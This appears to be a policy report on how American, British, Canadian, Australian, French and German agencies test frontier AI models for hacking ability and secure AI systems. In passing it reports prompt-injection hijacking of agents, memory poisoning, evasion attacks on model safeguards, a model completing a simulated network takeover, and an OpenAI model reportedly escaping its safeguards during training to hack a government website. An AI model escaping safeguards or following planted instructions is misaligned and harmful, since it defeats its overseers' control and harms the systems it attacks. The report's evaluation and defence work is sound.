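Single challenges are weak evidence of whether a model could attack an organisation, which takes many steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that this would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos, which finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single challenges, which no model could solve a year earlier.

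The institute also published the weaknesses of its test. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The result showed that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended network once it had a way in, but not how it would do against a well-protected one. A classified benchmark might measure this better, because the NSA knows what real defences look like, but outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark is better.

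CAISI's best-known cyber results concern Chinese models. Its September 2025 assessment of DeepSeek used public challenges and found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack agents built on the models by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. CAISI had an institutional interest in results that favoured American models, since its brief includes assessing rivals. But it described its methods, and others could download DeepSeek's models and rerun the public tests.

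Any of these results could be wrong, and some probably understate the danger, because a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the same model. But readers can see what the testers did and challenge it, whereas outsiders don't even have a list of the categories in the NSA's benchmark.

### A developer near the threshold

Suppose an American company has nearly finished a model that is good at finding software flaws. It plans to give the model to a few large customers on 1 March and to the public in April. Should the company take the model to the government, and what will happen if it does?

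The company can learn a fair amount by itself. It knows that only cyber ability counts, so a model with alarming biology skills but mediocre hacking skills would fall outside the definition. It can run public challenges, build its own simulated networks and compare its scores with those UK AISI published for Mythos. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to start such tests early and to have staff with security clearances ready. But the company cannot work out where the threshold is. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets it, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually does when federal agencies set standards.

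Whether a model meets the threshold could depend on the rule for counting successes. A model that completes a simulated attack in 30% of attempts, as Mythos did, would fall well below a threshold of a 50% success rate, but would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of meeting one that requires at least one success in ten attempts. Testers would also get different scores with the company's safeguards switched off, or with more computing power for each attempt. A company that does not know which of these rules applies could measure its model perfectly and still guess wrong about whether it qualifies.

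The order allows developers to approach the government about a model under development, but sets no time limit for an answer. The 30 days of access apply to models that are already covered, and the NSA presumably needs to test a model before it can tell whether it is covered. That earlier testing might count towards the 30 days or be added to them. The framework may settle this, and the companies that saw the draft may know. A company that did not see the draft should ask well before February if it wants to keep its launch date.

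If the director decides that the model is covered, the company hands it over and the government has until 1 March to test it. The Brennan Center doubts that a month is enough, because the two sides may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and fixes take time to reach users. It is also unclear what happens if the testers have not finished by 1 March. Legally, it seems the company may release the model anyway, but in practice it would have to consider what else the government could do.

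On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order and long before any classified test could take place, the Commerce Department used its export powers to tell Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apparently did so because another company had reported a way round the models' restrictions. The administration later lifted the limits. Voluntary testing under the order does not remove such powers, and a finding made during a test might give officials a reason to use them. A cautious company could conclude that submitting a model is risky, or that releasing one without the government's approval is riskier.

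The company faces other risks whether or not it joins. If it does, government testers would handle an unreleased product that competitors and foreign spies would like to have. The order promises protection for intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray advises companies to examine the detailed terms before joining. Levi and colleagues suggest that a company that stays out may be less likely to win federal contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner for early access to models. A developer that also sells to the government is therefore less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies.

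Another difficulty is that the order has no criteria for who qualifies as a partner, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. A bank that gets the model in March has an advantage over one that gets it in April, and the AI company may want to favour its best customers. Without published criteria, it is hard to tell whether a partner was chosen to protect national security or because of its connections.

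The process would work differently for a model just below the line. The director would decline to designate it, and the company would release it. Two months later, users might find that extra tools and repeated attempts make it much better at hacking. The order does not provide for another review after release, although the government could buy access like any other customer.

A French or Japanese developer with the same model faces a harder choice, because it would be giving an unreleased product to a foreign signals intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray expects that the developer's own government might object. If the Politico report is right, the scheme does not cover such a developer. Either way, the NSA would learn about a dangerous foreign model through its ordinary intelligence work or on the day of release.

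The company in the example could also decline to take part, and the government might then never know that the model was near the threshold. This seems unlikely for OpenAI or Anthropic, which want good relations with Washington and publish their own risk assessments, but it is more likely for a company with less to lose.

### Who should run the tests

OpenAI's answer was CAISI. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In doing so, OpenAI conceded a weakness in its case. The centre gets $10 million a year, has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

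The best argument for a civilian host is experience. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested unreleased models since 2024, and the cyber results above show that neither needed the NSA to do it. The NSA's own October guidance on incidents during training and testing relies partly on what CAISI learned from running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. Foreign developers would probably also be easier for a civilian host to deal with, because they already know NIST as a standards body, while the NSA is a spy agency.

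Openness is a limited reason to move the tests to NIST, because the move would make publication possible but not guarantee it. A civilian agency can publish its criteria and results, and UK AISI often does, but CAISI's recent silence suggests that a White House that wants secrecy can have it from a civilian agency too.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center raised a different objection, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His worry is reasonable, but moving the June process to a different host would not address it, because the process would still test only for hacking.

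Supporters of the NSA can point to its skill in attacking and defending networks, which few civilian testers match. Some of the best public evidence came on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office disclosed that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography (the codes that protect data) now in use. The agencies assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reported. Making and breaking codes was the NSA's original job, and CAISI could hardly have done that assessment alone. The agencies did not name the affected systems, so outsiders must take the conclusion on trust. They also did not connect the disclosures with the June testing process, so companies may bring such findings to the NSA regardless of who runs the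 benchmark.

Clearances are another reason to prefer the NSA. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. His argument applies only partly to CAISI, a civilian agency that can employ cleared staff. The NNSA case also shows that a security agency can supply knowledge for a test without running the whole process. The NSA has valuable access to foreign hackers' methods, but it could pass test cases to another agency.

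The NSA may not be able to judge a model neutrally, because it wants to use the same models in its own operations. If a model hacks well, the agency has reason both to report it as a danger and to acquire it.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned that one official both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the right expertise outside the process can catch an error. It proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These non-profits work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from AI developers. The NSA's director would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take up some of the limited time available. The assessors would also get much of their income from the Pentagon,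 the NSA's parent department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies. Still, they could catch technical mistakes, and the proposal would keep the tasks secret. Handing the whole job to CAISI would not solve the problem, since CAISI would then both set the standard and apply it.

On 10 November, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress that would divide the work differently. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would carry out the reviews, which would become compulsory. Developers would have to submit a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes, which would help with models that improve after their first review. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another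 30, and would look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. In general, a developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The bill would turn the NSA from an adviser into something close to a licensing authority, which Trump explicitly avoided in June. It would also make the agency responsible for biology, where it has no special expertise and would need help from the Energy Department's laboratories or others. By mid-November the bill had gone to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

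## Britain's cyber and intelligence agencies and the Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain's civilian institute tests frontier models, while its security agencies warn organisations about AI-assisted attacks, advise them on defence and fund research. GCHQ publishes most of this work through the NCSC. Britain has no equivalent to the NSA director's power to designate commercial models.

The NCSC made its first major contribution in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, when it published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They advise developers to work out how someone might attack a system before building it, keep track of where their data and components come from, protect the model's weights, and monitor how the system behaves in use.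 The NSA's centre covered only deployment in its first guidance, five months later. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

### Three forecasts

The NCSC has also published assessments of how AI changes hacking, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with academic work and industry knowledge, so their conclusions rest partly on evidence that readers cannot see. Readers can check the forecasts later, because British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale for probabilities. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

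The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years: the strongest states, other states and organised criminals, and novices. It forecast the biggest gain for novices writing phishing messages, and almost no help with lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to the rest of a network). The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the assessment advised keeping that assumption under review.

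That two-year forecast ran until January 2026 and may have been right for that period, but it was out of date within three months of ending. In April, Claude Mythos took over UK AISI's simulated company network in some of its attempts, a task that requires lateral movement. The analysts had also thought that AI could write malware capable of evading detection only if someone trained it on high-quality examples, which perhaps a few states possessed. An attacker who can gain access to a model like Mythos may not need a private collection of such examples.

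One judgement in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, has held up less well. The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and thought skilled people would still need to be involved. Less than a year later, Mythos completed the whole simulated attack by itself. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

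Strictly, the forecast has not failed. UK AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, the Australian case was an accident during training, and the NCSC had not detected any attacks by fully autonomous AI systems by July 2026 (Asokan, 2026, *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*). Events with a 25–35% chance also happen fairly often, so one occurrence would not refute the forecast. But the forecast was based on the view that automation would still need a skilled human operator, which no longer holds for weakly defended targets.

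Other parts of the assessment have been more accurate. The analysts expected AI to make existing methods of attack faster and cheaper without creating new ones. In November 2026, techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a trade association's summary of the NCSC's annual review, reported that the agency had not seen AI enable a new class of attack in any real attack. The analysts were also almost certain that a gap would open between organisations that kept up with AI and a large number that did not, and the NCSC now says the gap is widening.

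The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency now expects that criminals will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by then. In 2025 it judged there was only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

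A gap of 16 to 18 months between assessments is long because models improve quickly. The NCSC partly makes up for it with shorter warnings, such as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which it published in early December, only a month after the annual review.

### Advice and the Cyber Shield

Mythos also changed the NCSC's advice. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI tools exposed flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reported that he advised them to start with equipment that faces the internet and work inwards. An emergency of the kind he described came on 22 October, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found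 critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses.

Most of the other advice is familiar. In an open letter to business leaders, the government recommended the same protections against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones, including Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic security. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports NCSC figures that support this advice. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents in the year to August 2026 began in one of four well-known ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account.

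GCHQ also wants to use AI for cyber defence. In a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for a national cyber defence system built on AI agents. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported that she wanted it to work within five years and to cover energy, water, health care, transport and finance. The NCSC published more detailed plans on 7 July under the name Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in British systems, and "blue" agents would detect attacks, contain them and repair the damage. The NCSC is to provide the platform and data, and companies will build the tools.

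The plan depends on technology that does not yet exist. FutureScot listed six capabilities the plan needs, some of which require more research. One is AI reliable enough for a hospital or water company to let it change live systems. An agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could do as much harm as an attacker. Another is a way for different organisations' agents to cooperate while each organisation keeps control of its own.

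A smaller project has produced results. In its pilot, Project DROMOS used frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws.

### How LASR works

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) studies how attackers could exploit AI systems and how AI could help them attack other targets. Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, launched it at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024. Its money comes from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security projects across departments (LASR, 2024).

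The government put £8.22 million into LASR, which it called "catalytic" funding because it was meant to attract more from industry. By comparison, it promised UK AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026. Much of LASR's work takes place in its partners' own buildings.

| Partner | Role in LASR |
|---|---|
| GCHQ and NCSC | Work with Cisco on research and demonstration projects in north-west England |
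| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm | Helps apply findings to real situations |
| Alan Turing Institute | Studies weaknesses in models and ways to detect interference; organises research at other universities |
| University of Oxford | Trains doctoral students; studies AI supply chains and national preparedness |
| Queen's University Belfast | Combines AI and cyber security research in a hub that companies can use |
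| Plexal, a London innovation company | Recruits companies, runs their programmes and hosts a shared workspace |

The universities' roles are the clearest. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes a first group of ten doctoral students in computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. Much less is public about the roles of GCHQ and Dstl. TechRound, a business news site, says they bring expertise in applying research, which could mean anything from setting research questions to testing prototypes on secret systems. Sims, writing in Security Matters, also lists the Foreign Office, the science department and the civilian institute as partners.

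Plexal runs LASR's work with companies. In the first scheme, LASR Validate, six small firms spent six weeks in early 2025 working on ideas for AI security products with potential customers in finance, telecoms and defence. Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* lists the six, including Fendr, which makes tools that stop staff from leaking sensitive data into chatbots, and eCora, which seals software in a protected container so that the software's owner can run it on a machine they do not trust.

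Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. It then supported a ten-week programme on AI agents that offered small firms money, mentoring and access to tools. Cisco and the government sponsored a third programme, on AI supply chains, for which Plexal chose three firms. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* describes what they build. One of them, Tikos Technologies, traces activity inside a neural network to find weaknesses and possible misuse. LASR advertised further opportunities in 2026, on infrastructure, agents and supply chains.

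Cisco's involvement shows that the launch money attracted some private support. Without a figure for Cisco's contribution, it is impossible to say how much.

### Malware that hides from AI

Two problems that researchers at Queen's University Belfast brought to LASR show what AI security research involves. Research on both was already under way when the partnership began, according to Paul Miller, the deputy director of the university's cyber security centre, who is quoted in Plexal's *LASR work commences*.

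One is protecting AI-based malware detectors, particularly for the internet of things (cameras, sensors and other connected devices). A detector turns a program into a list of measurements *x*, such as which system functions it uses. A trained model gives the program a score *f(x)* for how suspicious it looks, and the detector blocks any program that scores above a threshold. An attacker tries to alter the program, perhaps by adding harmless code that never runs, so that it does the same damage but its new measurements *x′* score below the threshold. Anyone who can query the detector can try thousands of versions automatically.

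The standard defence is adversarial training. For each malware sample, the defender searches for the altered version that the detector finds hardest to recognise, then trains the detector on it. If *T(x)* is the set of altered versions that still work, *y* is the correct label, *L* measures the detector's error and *θ* stands for its adjustable weights, the defender chooses *θ* to minimise the average over all samples of

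max *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′*), *y*), where *x′* ranges over *T(x)*.

The detector learns to resist only the alterations in *T(x)*, the set the defender thought of, so an attacker who invents another kind may still get through. The repeated searches also slow down training, and a more sensitive detector may block more harmless programs. Small connected devices make this harder because they have little memory for a large model and use many kinds of processor.

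The other Belfast problem is formal verification of AI models in autonomous vehicles. Formal verification means proving that a system behaves correctly for every input in a given range, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Suppose a simple model makes a car brake whenever 2*a* − *b* is greater than 1, where *a* and *b* are sensor readings. If *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest possible result is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the car will brake for every combination of readings in these ranges, without anyone having to test them one by one.

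In real networks, which have many layers, the estimated range tends to widen at each layer until it is too broad to prove anything. A vehicle also uses several models together. If the model that interprets camera images mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, the vehicle can hit the cyclist even if the model that plans the route works perfectly. Belfast studies systems of models because proving each one safe on its own is not enough.

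The 2025 programme on AI agents was closer to product development. LASR (2025) wanted firms to build "the 'DNS and HTTPS of agents'". DNS finds a website's address from its name, and HTTPS lets a browser check that it has reached the right website and encrypts the connection. Agents from different companies would need something similar to find each other and reject impostors. But checking identity does not prevent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps for later, because a genuine agent can still pass that information on.

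The same programme covered agents that look up company documents before they answer. LASR wanted these agents to retrieve only documents they had permission to see, and to process them in confidential computing environments, where hardware keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. These measures protect the documents from theft, but they don't stop an agent from relying on a forged one.

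### What LASR has to show

LASR's record is thin for a two-year-old laboratory. Its clearest products are its programmes for companies, which have supported at least nine named firms. In March 2026 the research page on its website, *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment*, listed three themes but no papers. In May its home page still had placeholder text where the doctoral places should have been. LASR has also archived LASR Connect, its online community for people in the field.

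LASR's untidy website is weak evidence about its research. Oxford's doctoral students will need three or four years to finish, and researchers may publish through their universities without mentioning LASR prominently. Many papers that carry the name come from LASR Labs, an unrelated London programme for AI safety researchers. Some results may also be secret, since GCHQ and Dstl are partners.

LASR does not mention a second round of core funding or an independent evaluation in its descriptions of its programmes, but the government was still sponsoring company programmes in 2026. Evaluating the £8.22 million would require knowing how many of the firms won customers, whether any government system uses their products, and how many of the students go on to work in AI security. The last may matter most, because few people have both AI and cyber skills.

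### The Turing Institute's turn to defence

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had a defence and national security programme before it joined LASR. It also worked on health, the environment and other civilian subjects. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute asking it to make defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" its main focus. He also wanted new leadership and suggested that its long-term funding could depend on the changes. Jean Innes, the chief executive who had welcomed LASR, announced in September that she was stepping down.

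The change is probably useful for LASR, because it gives the Turing a stronger reason to do its job in the partnership, which is to involve other universities in national security research. It also shows that a government can gain security capacity by redirecting a civilian body, without opening a new unit inside an intelligence agency. But it takes away from the institute's other research and reduces its independence, since the ministers who pressed it to change direction also provide much of its budget.

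### Rival or complement?

UK AISI tests models, while the NCSC warns and advises organisations and responds to serious attacks. LASR funds longer-term research and helps firms turn it into products. These roles overlap somewhat because UK AISI also studies how to protect models from misuse, and its 2025 name change brought it closer to the security agencies.

The bodies do cooperate. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with the NCSC about using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate repairs. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with the science department, tries out frontier models in government cyber defence. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of how quickly the models have improved. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*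 (2026), the NCSC and AISI have also been working since October 2026 on how to respond when AI agents cause incidents.

Some of the institute's roughly 100 staff came from the intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This is evidence that the institute has recruited from the agencies, but not that they regularly exchange staff. There is little public evidence about whether GCHQ can use the unreleased models that developers lend to the institute. The institute works with the national security agencies on emerging threats, so those agencies presumably see at least some of its findings.

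On this evidence, LASR and the NCSC complement the civilian institute. LASR is too small to compete with it and includes it as a partner. The NCSC depends on others to measure new models, and the institute needs the NCSC to get its findings to hospitals, companies and local councils. The British agencies also have no formal role in judging commercial models before release, so they do not compete with the institute for the job that OpenAI wanted CAISI to have in Washington.

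American decisions could upset this arrangement. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos. By September the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported both developments. If the US tests models through the NSA, its closest foreign partner, GCHQ, might learn the results more easily than a civilian institute could. British ministers would then have a reason to move some of the work to GCHQ.

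So far they have done the opposite. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that the government had spent weeks negotiating with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's pre-release access to models. By then the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

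## Cyber and intelligence agencies in other countries

Other governments have built AI expertise in their security agencies in three main ways. Australia's signals intelligence agency mostly publishes advice. Canada's also builds AI tools and tests models for its own use. In France and Germany, the national cyber agency is part of the civilian institute.

| Country | Security body | Kind of agency | Civilian institute | Link between them |
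|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Signals intelligence and cyber security | Australian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Separate bodies |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Signals intelligence and cyber security | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | CSE lists the institute as a body to work with |
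| France | ANSSI | Cyber security | INESIA | ANSSI is one of four members |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Cyber security | AISI Deutschland | BSI is one of two founding agencies |

These categories are based on what the agencies make public. ASD could be running classified tests that would put it in the same group as CSE.

### Australia

On 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice on what models like it meant for cyber security. Three weeks later it published an assessment of what these models could and could not do (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). For evidence on Mythos, the assessment drew on UK AISI's evaluation, which ASD called the first independent one.

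In early July, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) for government, critical infrastructure and large companies. The guidance warns that attackers may use AI to write working exploits within hours and to combine several minor flaws into one attack, and it sorts the recommended defences by urgency. A week later the agency published advice on harnesses, the software around a model that plans tasks, checks results and coordinates several AI tools. It argued that an organisation with a good harness can get strong results from widely available models. In August the agency and the Australian Institute of Company Directors wrote guidance for company boards.

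The Department of Home Affairs took the same view of access. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department issued an advisory telling federal agencies that they could protect themselves without the most advanced models and should first apply ASD's Essential Eight, a list of basic protections. This is sensible advice for an agency that is behind on software updates, but the government as a whole also needs somebody to test the next model to find out what it can do. For Mythos, Australia relied on a British test.

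Australia's civilian institute is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Senator Tim Ayres announced it in November 2025 with a budget of A$29.9 million, according to Failure First, a website on AI safety. In May 2026 the institute signed an agreement with UK AISI to share information on frontier models, evaluation methods and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia's formal channel for learning how to test models is therefore between the two civilian institutes.

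### Canada

Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) gathers foreign signals intelligence, carries out cyber operations abroad and protects networks at home through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* gives a workforce of 4,178, which is 337 more than a year earlier. That figure includes staff such as linguists and codebreakers, so it doesn't show how large the AI teams are.

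In its AI strategy, Communications Security Establishment Canada committed to using AI in its own work, promoting secure AI across government, and countering hostile uses. It already had its own supercomputers and staff who had spent years building machine learning tools. One of these tools detects malware on government networks that ordinary antivirus software might miss. It isolates suspicious files, and staff mark the ones they think it has caught before commercial products have. If antivirus software later classifies a marked file as malware, staff know the tool was right and can use the result to improve it. However, a foreign state's custom malware may never reach an antivirus company, so a correct detection of it would remain unconfirmed.

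CSE also publishes some of its research. UMAP, an algorithm that its researchers first used to study malware, turns complex data into a picture in which similar items appear close together. Since its release in 2018, people have downloaded it more than 40 million times, and epidemiologists have used it to analyse COVID-19 data.

In the year to March 2026, CSE's researchers created evaluation datasets so that the agency and its partners could check how a model behaves before using it in operations. CSE could use such checks on a tool it is developing, which uses language models to translate more than 200 languages into English and French. The tool could pass by translating accurately, even if its models would also be useful to a hacker.

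Canada's Cyber Centre later gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reported on 2 June 2026 that the centre was among the newly authorised organisations. Anthropic was expanding its restricted programme from about 50 participants to roughly 200, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Global News that access would help the government protect Canadian institutions. He was describing the use of the model to find flaws, which does not require measuring how dangerous the model is. The access came eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, long after UK AISI had published its results.

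Canada's civilian institute is also abbreviated CAISI but is unrelated to the American one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) gives its initial funding as C$50 million over five years. The institute pays for research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and runs government projects with the National Research Council. By the date of the note, it had started 13 of these government projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents.

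CSE's strategy named the institute as one of the bodies it wanted to work with on testing. The industry department's note describes the institute's partners at some length but does not mention CSE. The two may cooperate privately. If they don't, Canada's access to Mythos and its research on evaluation are in separate organisations that don't work together.

### France

ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, protects government systems and advises other organisations. It has been part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, since 2009, but it is not an intelligence agency. Its AI work covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attackers who use AI.

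In January 2025 the French government created INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, by bringing together ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and three other public bodies. These are Inria, which researches computer science; PEReN, a government office of technical experts on digital regulation; and LNE, the national testing and measurement laboratory, which says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems (LNE, 2025). ANSSI can therefore contribute its knowledge of attacks without building a complete testing laboratory.

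The defence secretariat leads INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to Indiplomacy. That makes INESIA less civilian than its British counterpart, which is part of the science department.

In June 2025 ANSSI started PANAME with PEReN, CNIL (the data protection regulator) and a research project led by Inria. The partners are building software that tests whether someone could recover personal data from an AI model. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, for example, an attacker might get the model to repeat part of a record, or work out which patient a record describes. The hospital could use the software to check for such leaks first. In March 2026 the partners were still looking for organisations to try it (CNIL, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME*, 2026).

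ANSSI also ran an exercise around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that simulated a cyberattack on an AI system. The agency wanted AI and cyber security specialists to learn from each other and to find out what information they would need to share in a serious incident (ANSSI, 2025). An exercise like this improves a government's response to attacks on AI systems, but it does not measure what a frontier model can do.

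### Germany

The BSI tested AI systems before language models became prominent. From 2019 it worked with Germany's technical inspection associations on requirements for AI in transport, and it examined whether software could still recognise traffic signs in bad weather or when the signs were dirty or damaged. In 2021 it opened a site on the university campus in Saarbrücken. Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, said the site had about 30 staff and two AI units, one working on the security of AI and the other on assessment methods and consumer protection. Public staff figures for security agencies' AI sites are rare.

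The BSI develops test criteria, methods and tools, and advises people who run AI systems. In November 2025 it published guidance for developers and IT managers on evasion attacks, in which someone writes an input meant to get round a language model's safeguards.

This expertise was of little use on Mythos without access to the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that, in a Politico survey of eight European cyber agencies in April 2026, only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her staff some insight into how the model worked, but they had not been able to test it. The next month she told members of parliament in a closed meeting that the BSI had to rely on its British and American counterparts, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul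 "Mythos"*, citing Politico.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government announced its opening on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, by the legal scholars Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), describes a first phase that uses existing staff. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is responsible for security, and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The government plans to expand the institute later, but by August it had not settled the legal form or the funding, for which proposals ranged from €60 million to at least €75 million a year.

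Using existing agencies let the institute start quickly, but it may discourage developers from voluntarily sharing unreleased models. The BSI can enforce information security law, and the Federal Network Agency is the centre of Germany's enforcement of the EU AI Act, so a developer might worry that one of them will use the institute's findings against it. The government says the institute will not regulate anyone. Pralle and colleagues suggest going further, with the institute passing the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer. That would be hard in the first phase, because the agencies' own staff do the institute's work. It would also leave the BSI less able to warn others about a particular model.

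### Singapore and South Korea

Less is public about the security agencies' AI work in Singapore and South Korea. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, and its civilian institute is at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea's civilian institute is at a state electronics research institute, separate from the National Intelligence Service, which also handles government cyber security. Both security agencies signed a French-led paper on AI risks in 2025. On this evidence, they belong in the same group as Australia's agency, which issues or endorses guidance.

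### Why the arrangements differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of agency each country already had. The American, British, Canadian and Australian cyber agencies that lead on AI are all part of signals intelligence agencies, or work closely with them, and all four countries put their civilian institutes in departments for industry, commerce or science. France and Germany had cyber agencies that do not spy, so they could include them in an institute without making developers and foreign partners think they were dealing with an intelligence service. But Singapore, whose cyber agency does not spy either, has its institute at a university.

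Another reason is how each government started its institute. Canada gave its institute new money and could draw on three well-known AI research centres. France and Germany built theirs from existing public bodies, few of which knew as much about attacks on AI as ANSSI and the BSI. Germany's National Security Council made the decision two months after the government found itself without access to Mythos, so the choice of a cyber agency is not surprising.

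Access depends heavily on American companies, and Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. Britain and Canada are close American intelligence allies, which may have helped them get access. But Britain also had a well-funded institute with a record of testing models, so its earlier access may have had little to do with the alliance. Canada is better evidence for the value of a security agency, because its Cyber Centre received the model.

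CSE can build and test its own tools because its codebreaking work required large computers and skilled mathematicians, both of which are useful for machine learning. The BSI has never had a codebreaking mission.

### How joint guidance is made

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members' cyber agencies publish much of their AI advice together, often with other countries. Usually one or two agencies lead the drafting and the others co-sign. In Kühn's list of joint publications, the NCSC and CISA led the 2023 guidelines on developing AI systems, Australia led a 2024 paper on using AI, and ANSSI led a 2025 paper on AI's cyber risks.

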